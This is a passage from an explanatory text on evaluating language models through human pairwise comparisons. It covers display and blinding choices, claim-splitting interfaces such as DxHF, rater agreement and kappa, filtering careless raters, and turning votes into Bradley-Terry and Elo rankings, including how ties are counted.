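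The problem is most obvious when the responses come from a website that already displays votes. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) hid vote counts, author names and timestamps when they had 100 students compare AI answers with real ones from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. A date could have revealed which answer was real, because a chatbot is unlikely to have written an answer from 2020.

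If raters can see how many votes each response has received, their preferences will shift towards the one with more votes. Raters who see the same pair without the counts won't show this shift. Raters who have all seen the same counts may also agree more often, which can make the data look better than it is.

### Panels, formatting and loading times

Few experiments seem to have tested these choices directly, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense. Both panels should have the same width, height and font. Zhang and colleagues let raters scroll within each panel when an answer was too long to fit. Raters who can't scroll, or don't notice that they can, judge a long answer by its opening. Signs of this may include votes cast too quickly for anyone to have read both answers, or long answers that do worse on small screens than on large ones.

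Models often write headings, bold text and tables with symbols such as asterisks and vertical bars, which a chat window converts into formatting. If the comparison screen shows the raw symbols, tables are hard to read, and models that use many of them lose votes they would win in a real chat. The screen should therefore show responses as users will see them. Raters may still favour attractive formatting, but statistical corrections can later remove some of that effect.

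Instructions can't fully make up for a poor display. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which compares screen designs, asked users to focus on layout, colour and style and to ignore placeholder text and images that hadn't loaded. Users may try, but the blank space where an image should be still affects how a page looks.

Chatbots usually show their text as they produce it. If one response finishes in two seconds and the other takes twenty, the rater will probably read the fast one first and may rate the slow one lower because of the wait. Speed can also reveal which model is which. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), which compared synthetic speech in ten Indian languages, avoided streaming and generated all the audio under consistent settings. For text, the software can wait until both responses are ready before showing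 either. Speed matters to users, but researchers can measure it separately. To check whether delay affects ratings, they can delay one of two responses from the same model and see whether it loses more often.

### Asking the overall question first

Anand and colleagues collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven speech systems from over 1,900 native speakers. A rater first sees a sentence, listens to two anonymous recordings of it in random order, and chooses one of them, "both good" or "both bad". The software then locks this choice permanently before showing six detailed questions on intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, background noise and hallucinations (here, skipped words or unintended sounds).

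The lock prevents post-hoc rationalisation, in which people revise a judgement to fit reasons they think of afterwards. Suppose a rater prefers recording A because the voice is livelier, then marks B as better on pronunciation and noise. Without the lock, the rater might go back and switch to B to be consistent, despite still finding A more pleasant to listen to. Hiding the detailed questions also keeps them from drawing the rater's attention to a faint hiss that most listeners would never notice.

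But locking the first answer doesn't stop it from influencing the later ones. Someone who has committed to A may mark A higher on everything. The researchers trained a model to predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers, and it was right 86.1 per cent of the time in languages it hadn't been trained on. They conclude that raters apply stable criteria across languages, but the accuracy would also be high if raters made their detailed answers match the choice they had locked in.

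Other researchers, like NVIDIA, asked for detailed feedback before the overall choice. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters highlighted passages they liked in green and passages they disliked in red, then chose a winner with those highlights in mind. But in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, users chose first, then saw their choice again in a follow-up, wrote two or three sentences explaining it and could change their minds.

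Whether raters should choose an answer before or after checking the details depends on what the researchers want to measure. An early choice that raters can't change later suits a study of how ordinary users react. A lawyer comparing two contracts should probably look for missing clauses before choosing. If raters can revise their choice, the software should keep both versions so that researchers can see which judgements changed.

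One question on a page can also affect the answers to another. Zhang and colleagues asked raters which answer looked more human and, right below, which one they would prefer to like or endorse. Raters judged AI answers written without special help to be more human than the real ones in only 6.7 per cent of pairs, but preferred them in 60.4 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the first question may have primed raters' answers to the second. If people mark down text that they believe is AI-written, as the workers in the labelling experiment did, the AI answers might have won by more if the preference question had been asked alone. Reversing the order of the questions for half the raters would help to test this.

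### DxHF: splitting long responses into claims

Besides remembering one long response while reading the other, a rater has to find the passages that deal with the same point and compare them. Raters who are tired or in a hurry will skip some of this. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does part of the work for them:

1. The software splits each response into sentences, and OpenAI's GPT-4o breaks these into claims that contain one piece of information each. "Water the plant weekly and keep it out of direct sun" would become two claims.
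2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The screen shows less relevant claims in a lighter grey.
3. The software links claims with similar meanings across the two responses, and GPT-4o labels each link with a keyword. When the rater points at a keyword, the two claims and the original passages light up.

The full responses stay available, and raters open the claims with a button. The researchers also tried coloured backgrounds and direct lines between claims, but these made the screen too cluttered.

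They first tested the idea on simulated raters. GPT-4o scored whole responses or single claims, and they then added different amounts of randomness to the choice. Splitting responses into claims helped most when choices were very random, which suggested that it might help uncertain people.

The main study had 160 participants, recruited through the research site Prolific. Each judged five pairs with DxHF and five on an ordinary side-by-side screen, and the researchers varied which screen came first. Participants picked the more helpful response and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They chose the "correct" response 66.3 per cent of the time with DxHF and 61.6 per cent on the ordinary screen, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (p = 0.03). The gain was 6.4 points among the less certain participants.

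DxHF added 18 seconds to the average comparison and produced about one more correct answer in every 21 comparisons, so each additional correct answer took a little over six minutes of extra work. The researchers didn't test whether spending that time on additional raters would be better.

The study used only ten pairs, so the result may depend heavily on those ten. The researchers also excluded short responses, pairs with a large difference in length and questions that needed specialist knowledge. Many of the remaining responses may have been only a few paragraphs long, so it is hard to say whether DxHF would help with ten-page reports.

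### What counted as correct

The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. The study treated the crowdworker's choice as correct, so accuracy here means agreement with the crowdworkers. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) points out that Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with them. A participant who chose the other response because DxHF helped them find a mistake the crowdworker had missed would have been marked wrong.

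Extracting the claims can also distort a response. GPT-4o was instructed to use only words from the original, but it sometimes added or changed a few. It could separate a claim from its condition. "The rice is safe to reheat unless it stood out overnight" might turn into "The rice is safe to reheat", which is dangerous advice. The relevance model could fade an important warning. Tone and coherence mostly disappear in a list of claims, and Shi and colleagues say DxHF isn't suited to judging them. One participant warned that the analysis could mislead people who didn't also read the whole text.

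The researchers recruited 36 more people to see which features mattered. Each person judged three pairs with the full DxHF, three without the links and three without the fading. Out of 108 judgements per version, 72, 71 and 68 were correct (66.7, 65.7 and 63 per cent). These differences are much too small to show that either feature improves accuracy, though participants rated the full version as more useful (p = 0.02). All three versions split the text into claims, so the test can't measure how much the splitting contributed.

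Raters can also compare whole groups at once. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this works better than comparing pairs, but they tested it on robot-like control tasks, such as teaching a simulated figure to walk, not on text.

### An earlier pilot with summaries

Gooding and colleagues, at Google, had already tested a simpler aid. Their six annotators had at least six months' experience judging summaries. On the old screen, they picked the best of five summaries of an article. On the new one, they could click a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and the summaries. They judged summaries of 500 articles on each screen, with three judgements per article.

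Average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when raters always agree, fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. The new screen may not have caused the drop, because the task had also become harder. Annotators now ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked instead of picking one. They were also new to the screen, and kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations.

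All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, including one who never used it. The researchers suspect that employees may feel obliged to praise a new tool. The usefulness ratings for DxHF also call for caution, although its participants weren't employees. The software logs were more informative. How often annotators changed their top choice was related to how much they agreed, so changes of mind can help identify difficult items.

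### Checklist for piloting a screen

A small pilot can catch most of these problems before they affect thousands of votes.

- **Try awkward responses.** Put a wide table, a block of code and a very long answer in each panel, on every kind of device that raters will use.
- **Show identical responses.** Put the same text on both sides. If there is a tie button, most raters should use it. If they have to choose, left and right should each get about half the clicks. With $n$ independent judgements and no bias, the left share should fall within $0.5 \pm 0.98/\sqrt{n}$ about 95 per cent of the time. That is 40 to 60 per cent for 100 judgements and 45 to 55 per cent for 400. A gap as small as the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference* would take around 900 to detect.
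- **Repeat some pairs with the sides swapped.** Raters may spot identical texts and click anything, so real pairs are a useful second test. Leave enough time between the two showings for raters to forget the first.
- **Include a question with a known answer.** *LLMAdBench* uses one to filter out inattentive raters.
- **Ask raters to guess the models.** Do this at the end, so that the question doesn't influence their votes. If they guess much better than chance, something on the screen or in the text is giving the models away.
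- **Reverse the question order for half the raters.** If the overall preferences differ, decide which order fits the purpose and keep to it.
- **Change one thing at a time.** When testing a new layout, use the same task and similar pairs on both screens, and give raters some practice first.
- **Check what raters do.** Log scrolling, reading time, changes of mind and use of any special features.
- **Don't take consistency as proof of fairness.** In *LLMAdBench*, random halves of the data gave nearly the same preferences both with and without the label. If most raters share a bias, it will appear in both halves.

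## Choosing prompts and raters, and checking that raters agree

A win rate describes one set of prompts and one group of raters. Suppose model K beats model M in 55 per cent of comparisons on everyday prompts, but in only 35 per cent on coding and maths prompts. With the same models and raters, K wins 52 per cent of comparisons overall if 16 per cent of the prompts are coding or maths, but only 45 per cent if half are.

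The choice of raters matters just as much. A stranger can say which message to the neighbour sounds friendlier, but only the person who asked for it knows whether they start work early. And someone who isn't a tax lawyer can't say much about a tax opinion. Most comparisons use one of three arrangements:

| Who judges | Source of the prompts | Whose standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters with written guidelines | Researchers pick them | The researchers' | Raters have to guess what the user wanted |
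| Experts in the field | Experts' own work | The profession's | Slow and expensive |
| Users | Their own questions | Each user's own | Hard to check for carelessness |

### What the prompts are about

SEAL Showdown is a public leaderboard launched in September 2025 by Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. About 16 per cent of its prompts are technical, with coding at 12.4 per cent and reasoning at 4 per cent, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). The rest are mostly factual questions, small talk and requests to write something.

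This mix affected the ranking. Some Claude models came in two versions, an ordinary one and a thinking one that worked through a problem at length before answering. The thinking versions beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to give them a clear lead overall. A company that mainly needs help with difficult problems would draw the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking.

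OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on work they had done, often with files attached. The 220 tasks that OpenAI graded and published would take an expert 9.5 hours on average. Models' win rates against human work were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on plain text and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on all other file types, such as slides and spreadsheets, so a different share of slides could change which model leads.

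The experts who graded the work considered 89 per cent of the prompts well specified, but real requests are often vaguer. To test the effect of vagueness, the researchers shortened the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The main results therefore apply to people who explain exactly what they want.

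### Paid raters with written guidelines

Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The researchers first judged many pairs and discussed disagreements with a few early raters, then wrote the instructions. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of examples. On some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

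In the main task, raters wrote what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then gave their preference on a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and discuss disagreements with them. Raters earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they made, which gave them less reason to rush.

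The researchers kept the raters who agreed with them, so the 77 per cent agreement between the two groups mainly shows how well the raters had learned the researchers' standard. It doesn't show that other readers would prefer the same summaries.

Raters' standards can also drift. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between a baseline model and the human-written reference in most batches. The baseline's win rate stayed about constant. Without such a fixed comparison, it is hard to tell whether a new model is better or the raters' standards have changed.

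### Experts judging work in their own field

The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks had 14 years' experience on average and had passed a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI recruited other experts from the same occupations to grade the work. Each grader saw the request and its files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking in detail. The main comparison was between a model's work and a human professional's. Graders judged 47.6 per cent of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as the human's or better.

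Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which took over an hour each on average, or about 2,000 hours of expert work. An automated grader is much cheaper, but the researchers still recommend human experts.

The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the work unchanged. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Editing the text would have hidden the source better, but the experts would no longer have been judging the models' original work.

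Experts also notice different things from other readers. On SciArena, a site from the research institute Ai2, researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. Ai2 counted 3,919 votes from 1,693 users, who left 985 written explanations. In these, users mentioned the quality of the citations more often than any other factor. A rater who doesn't know the literature may not notice that an answer cites the wrong papers.

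### Users judging answers to their own questions

On Showdown, contributors from Scale's network chat with whichever model they like. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they are not paid to vote but get free use of models that would normally cost hundreds of dollars a month.

The app occasionally offers users a comparison, which they must accept or skip before seeing either answer. If they could see the answers first, they might skip long or difficult pairs, and most of the remaining votes would be on easy ones. When a user accepts, one answer comes from the model they have been using and the other from another model. The models' names stay hidden until the user votes, and the conversation then continues from the winning answer.

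Users know what they meant by their question and whether the answer helps, which no paid rater can know for certain. But users may also recognise the style of one of the two models, because they have just read several of its answers. Scale AI includes a term for this in its statistical model.

Scale AI deals with careless votes mainly by preventing them. It verifies users, limits each person to one account and lets people skip votes. About 60 per cent of participants voted three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3 per cent of all votes. No single careless user can therefore have much influence, but three votes are far too few to tell whether someone is careless.

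Showdown's users are unrepresentative of the public too. Their median age is 31, and nearly nine in ten have been to college. Some may have practice judging AI answers, since Scale recruits them from the people who contribute to its data.

The two arrangements can give very different impressions of the same model. On GDPval, GPT-5 beat OpenAI's earlier models and stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. Scale AI reports in its *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 that users consistently ranked the model well below others, although a chat version was among the leaders. The prompts, raters and settings all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the gap.

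### Detecting careless users without an answer key

To check paid raters, employers can include questions with known answers or show the same pair twice. A chatbot company can't do this easily, because users choose their own questions. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users one answer from each of two models of unequal strength. Careful users should prefer the stronger model more than half the time, while careless users should pick each model about equally often.

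Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicks) to 1. The chance that the user picks the stronger model is then

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.74, an attentive user should pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 votes, and a careless one in about 25. That difference is usually large enough to tell them apart. Three votes are too few, because a careless user picks the stronger model all three times in 12.5 per cent of cases, and an attentive user does so in only 41 per cent.

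Votes alone can't determine both $\eta$ and $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive ($\eta$ = 1) with $\mu$ = 0.6, or mostly careless ($\eta$ = 0.2) with $\mu$ = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest first having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$. An algorithm then estimates the distribution of attentiveness across all users and uses each person's votes to estimate where they fall in it.

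They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. They kept the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive and trained a small language model on their votes. Its win rate against the untrained version was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than when it was trained on everyone's votes. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless users looked alike.

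Real users may be harder to sort. Someone who reads carefully but likes short answers may usually prefer the weaker model, and the formula would classify them as careless. Cai and Li assume for most of their analysis that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, and suggest grouping similar users where it varies. The method is also awkward for measuring models, because dropping people who don't favour the stronger model raises its win rate. Researchers would need to estimate attentiveness on one pair of models and then compare a different pair.

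### Agreement and kappa

Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 35 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Rater 1: B | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Rater 1: tie | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 40 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 30 + 5 = 70 pairs, or 70 per cent. Some of this would happen by luck. If each rater kept the same totals but answered at random, both would say A in 0.45 × 0.45 of cases, both B in 0.40 × 0.40 and both tie in 0.15 × 0.15, which adds up to 38.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

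$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.385}{1 - 0.385} \approx 0.51$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, which on its own would give a kappa of 0.

How we count ties greatly affects the agreement rate. If we drop every pair that either rater called a tie, the raters agree on 65 of the remaining 75 pairs, which raises agreement from 70 to 87 per cent and kappa to 0.73. If we keep all the pairs but count a win against a tie as half an agreement, agreement is 80 per cent.

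Published agreement figures treat ties differently. The GDPval experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, with a win against a tie counted as half an agreement. Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, so their figures of 77 per cent between raters and researchers and 73 per cent among researchers were calculated the same way as the 87 per cent in the example. Because of this difference, the similar figures don't show that summaries and professional work are about equally easy to judge.

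Agreement also rises when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model in GDPval, had a win rate of 12.5 per cent against the human professionals. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5 per cent of the time would agree in 78 per cent of cases. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39 per cent, the same calculation gives 52 per cent. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, partly because graders could more easily tell those models' work from a human's.

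Kappa corrects for the high chance agreement that arises when one competitor usually wins, but only if the labels are the competitors' names. Suppose two graders agree on 85 per cent of comparisons between GPT-4o and a human. With the labels "model" and "human", chance agreement is 78 per cent and kappa is 0.31. With "left" and "right", and the sides randomised, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.70. Researchers who report kappa should therefore state which labels they used and how they handled ties.

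### Do raters agree with themselves?

If two people disagree, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have misread something. Asking the same person twice helps to tell these apart. In the main study of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people took questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared an answer that used personal information about them with one that didn't. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

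| First judgement | Same side again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, and the participants were judging answers to their own questions, so 68 per cent is rather low. However, the test was small, and even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 79 per cent. The gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible but could be due to chance. Even a small change, from "slightly better" to "about the same", counted as a failure to repeat.

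This gives a useful standard for judging agreement between different people. Leaving ties aside, suppose someone picks one of two responses 80 per cent of the time whenever they see the pair. They make the same choice twice in

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

or 68 per cent of cases. Two people with exactly the same leaning would also agree only 68 per cent of the time. Agreement of around 70 per cent between raters therefore doesn't show that their tastes differ.

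### Why noisy votes can give a stable result

Suppose raters would prefer model K to model M in 60 per cent of comparisons if they had time to think, but each vote matches the considered preference only 80 per cent of the time. K's expected win rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

Like careless clicks, this noise shrinks K's lead but doesn't reverse it. With 2,400 independent votes, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so K is clearly ahead even though one vote in five is wrong. But errors cancel only if they are equally likely to favour either model. If tired raters tend to pick the longer response, collecting more votes will make the wrong result look more certain.

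*LLMAdBench* gives an idea of how stable an average can be. Its raters compared four positions for an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The researchers split the 258 conversations into random halves 100 times, calculated how popular each position was in each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. They then applied the Spearman-Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of the full dataset from the correlation $r$ between its halves:

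$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

For overall preference, the result was 0.975 when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it didn't. Such figures correspond to a correlation of around 0.95 between the halves.

These figures apply only to the average popularity of four positions. The number of judgements works out at one per question for each pair, so the figures don't show how often two raters would have agreed. The researchers split the data by conversation, so the same 12 raters, all university students and researchers, contributed to both halves. To find out whether other people would prefer the same positions, the researchers would need to split the data by rater, and preferably recruit a more varied group.

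### Error or taste?

Raters sometimes disagree because their tastes differ. If ten people ask for a metaphor about time, there's no reason for them all to like the same one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended prompts that people had sent to chatbots, made ten pairs of responses for each, and had 25 people judge every pair, which gave 12,500 comparisons. Most datasets have only about three judgements per pair.

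They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of raters who chose option $i$. With two options, a 13 to 12 split has an entropy of almost exactly 1 and a 24 to 1 split has 0.24. Most pairs were towards the high end, and on some, the votes were spread almost evenly across all the options. Jiang and colleagues see this as a difference in individual preferences between responses of similar quality. They also found that reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less well on these pairs.

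That is a reasonable interpretation for metaphors, but a split vote can't prove it, because 25 people clicking at random would also split about evenly. Three further checks can help:

- Ask the same people again. If the 13 and the 12 mostly stick to their choices, they have different tastes. If many switch, the responses are probably too close to call.
- Look for patterns across pairs. Someone who consistently picks the plainer metaphor has a preference that a random clicker wouldn't show.
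- Let raters discuss the pair or show them what they missed. An error should disappear once someone points out a wrong date, whereas a preference for plain language should survive.

Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Many of their disagreements may therefore have been oversights, although people also give way to each other in discussions.

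For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how bad its work was. In about 23 per cent of these ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The two experts may have disagreed because one missed a wrong calculation or because they wanted different layouts. The written justifications are the best place to find out, and a spreadsheet can settle a disagreement over a calculation.

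### Differences between groups of users

Tastes may also differ between countries or age groups. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) reports that ChatGPT led in Europe, while Claude and ChatGPT tied for first on the other continents, with Gemini also tied in Africa and Oceania. ChatGPT also led among users aged 30 to 50, and Gemini did better with non-English users than with English ones.

Some of these differences may be due to sample size. On Showdown, models tie when the confidence intervals of their scores overlap, and smaller groups have wider intervals. Only 2.1 per cent of users are in Oceania and 8.6 per cent in Africa, so the three-way ties there may just mean that Scale had too few votes to separate the models.

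The groups also asked different questions. If Brazilians write in Portuguese and one model is weak in Portuguese, that model will do badly in Brazil even if Brazilians have the same tastes as everyone else. To isolate taste, a study would need people from each group to judge the same pairs, with enough raters per group to estimate how much its members disagree. With too few raters, normal variation between individuals can look like a difference between countries.

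If the groups differ, the overall winner depends on how many people from each took part, so the results for each large group are worth publishing next to the average.

### Attention checks and gold items

An attention check is a question that anyone who has read the responses can answer. A gold item is a comparison whose correct verdict the researchers have already decided. Both work best when the answer isn't a matter of taste. *LLMAdBench* asked raters in which version the advertisement appeared earlier, then compared the text they submitted as the advertisement with the actual advertisement. If a record failed either check, the researchers had someone judge the pair again, so no pair was dropped from the data.

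A single two-way gold item is a weak test, because a random clicker passes it half the time. Requiring five correct answers out of five reduces that to 3 per cent, but if careful raters get each item right 95 per cent of the time, 23 per cent of them will miss at least one. A better rule is to use ten items and allow two mistakes, which passes about 99 per cent of careful raters and 5 per cent of random clickers.

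Passing such a test shows that a rater was paying attention, but not that they can spot a mistake in a contract. Harder gold items can test expertise, though they are risky when the verdict is partly subjective. A rater who fails by preferring the plainer of two metaphors may just disagree with the researchers, and removing such raters makes agreement look higher than it would be among the public.

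### How many raters per pair

Three raters are often too few to show what people think of one pair. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response A. A majority of three raters will pick B 35 per cent of the time, and all three will agree 28 per cent of the time, even though the public is divided. With 25 raters, the majority still picks B about 15 per cent of the time.

The benefit of extra raters is also limited, because people tend to make the same mistakes. In the data of Stiennon and colleagues, single raters matched the researchers' choice 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three matched it 77 per cent of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, the majority figure would have been 81 per cent.

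For an overall win rate, it is usually better to spread the votes over more prompts. Let $N$ be the total number of votes, with $k$ raters for each prompt. The variance of the win rate is roughly

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_r^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variation between prompts and $\sigma_r^2$ the variation between raters on the same prompt. For a fixed $N$, this is smallest when $k$ is 1. That is why Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per pair and used shared items only to monitor quality. If good prompts are scarce, as in GDPval, more raters per prompt may be the only way to get more information.

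### What filtering discards

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing bad votes generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence judgements were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others didn't help. This seems to conflict with Cai and Li's simulation, in which filtering helped. However, in one of the simulation's settings, a fifth of the users clicked at random most of the time, whereas Stiennon's team had already let its worst raters go.

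Filtering can also change what the data measure. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which their raters' verdicts were too far apart, which removed careless votes but also pairs on which people really differ.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers started with 972 judgements, not counting the repeats, and removed 151 because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks or odd behaviour, which left 821. They then trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference, 30 per cent of the original number, because slight preferences had proved less repeatable. The model predicted people's choices correctly in 72.8 per cent of these. It would probably do worse on the ties and slight preferences, which made up nearly two-thirds of the 821.

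## Turning comparisons into scores and rankings

The simplest way to turn votes into a ranking is to sort the models by win rate. This works only if all the models faced equally strong opponents, which they rarely do.

### Why raw win rates mislead

Suppose model K wins 80 of 100 comparisons against a weak model W, and model M wins 45 of 100 against a strong model S. K has the higher win rate, but if S beats W in 90 of 100 comparisons, M is probably better.

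Odds (wins divided by losses) measure the size of an advantage. S beats W at odds of 9, and M's odds against S are 45/55, or 0.82. If odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, M's odds against W should be 0.82 × 9 = 7.4. K's odds against W are 4, so M should beat K at odds of 7.4 to 4, or in about 65 per cent of comparisons.

Public sites deliberately show some pairs of models more often than others, which skews raw win rates. Chiang and colleagues favoured closely matched models because those results are the most uncertain. Strong models therefore mostly met other strong models, which kept their raw win rates closer to 50 per cent.

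Another option is to score each model by the plain average of its win rates against every other model, but this requires votes on every pair. Arena's text leaderboard had 427 models in November 2026, which make 90,951 pairs. Many older models had probably left the site before newer ones arrived, leaving those pairs without votes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual solution in 1952. Their model gives each competitor $i$ one strength score $s_i$ and predicts results from the difference between scores:

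$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues uses the same formula but scores each response separately, while here each language model has one score for all prompts. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds that model $i$ beats model $j$ is $s_i - s_j$. Odds therefore multiply along a chain, as in the example, and the scores predict a result even for two models that have never been compared directly.

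Finding the scores is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes. Each vote is a row and each model a column, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for the rest:

| Vote | K | M | S | W | Left won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (left) beats W | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| M (right) beats S | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With those scores, each model's predicted number of wins in the recorded comparisons equals its actual number. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one model's score and measures the others relative to it.

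Chiang and colleagues also give more weight to votes on pairs that the site showed less often. This stops the most frequent pairings from dominating the fit, which matters because the formula is only approximately right. If it were exactly right, the weights would hardly change the scores on average.

### What a gap in points means

Arena converts the scores to a scale on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and adds a constant. The scale comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. With scores $R$ on this scale,

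$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The constant is arbitrary, so a score of 1,500 means nothing by itself, and scores from two different sites aren't comparable.

Chatbot Arena originally used Elo ratings, which are updated after every game and therefore give recent games more influence. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so it is better to fit all its votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry scores because they are better for statistical estimation.

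Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes. The gap is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{60}{40} \approx 70 \text{ points}$$

The standard error of the natural logarithm of the odds is $\sqrt{1/60 + 1/40} = 0.204$. One unit on this log scale equals $400/\ln 10 = 173.7$ points, so the 95 per cent margin is $1.96 \times 0.204 \times 173.7$, or about 69 points. The interval runs from roughly 1 to 140 points. So after 100 votes, A could be barely better than B or good enough to win 69 per cent of the time.

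For closely matched models, the margin of error after $n$ direct votes is about $681/\sqrt{n}$ points. Showing that a 15-point gap isn't due to chance takes around 2,000 direct votes, and a 5-point gap takes more than 18,000.

### Counting ties

The basic formula does not account for ties. Suppose A has 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties against B. Dropping the ties leaves 45 wins in 75 votes, which is 60 per cent again and gives 70 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 57.5 wins out of 100, or about 53 points. With so few votes, the intervals for both estimates include zero.

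The way ties are counted can greatly change the gap between two models. If model A has 3 wins, 1 loss and 96 ties against model B, its lead is 191 points when ties are dropped and 7 when they count as half wins. The first figure measures A's lead only in votes where the voter saw a difference, and the second is a better guide to how much users would gain by switching models.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe how Chatbot Arena handled ties. It entered every win or loss twice and every tie as one win and one loss, so a tie counted as half a win for each model. Arena also publishes a version of its text leaderboard without ties. In mid-November 2026, the model in hundredth place was 87 points behind the leader on the standard board and 113 points behind on the board without ties. Leaving out ties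 also widened the confidence intervals, since it removed votes, including almost a quarter of the leader's.

A third method, which R. R. Davidson published in 1970, gives ties their own probability. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are proportional to $e^{d/2}$, $e^{-d/2}$ and $\nu$, where $\nu$ is larger when voters call ties more readily. For A and B on their own, this method gives the same 70 points as dropping the ties, with $\nu$ at 0.68. It lets researchers study how often two models tie separately from how one-sided the other votes are.

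### The top of a real leaderboard

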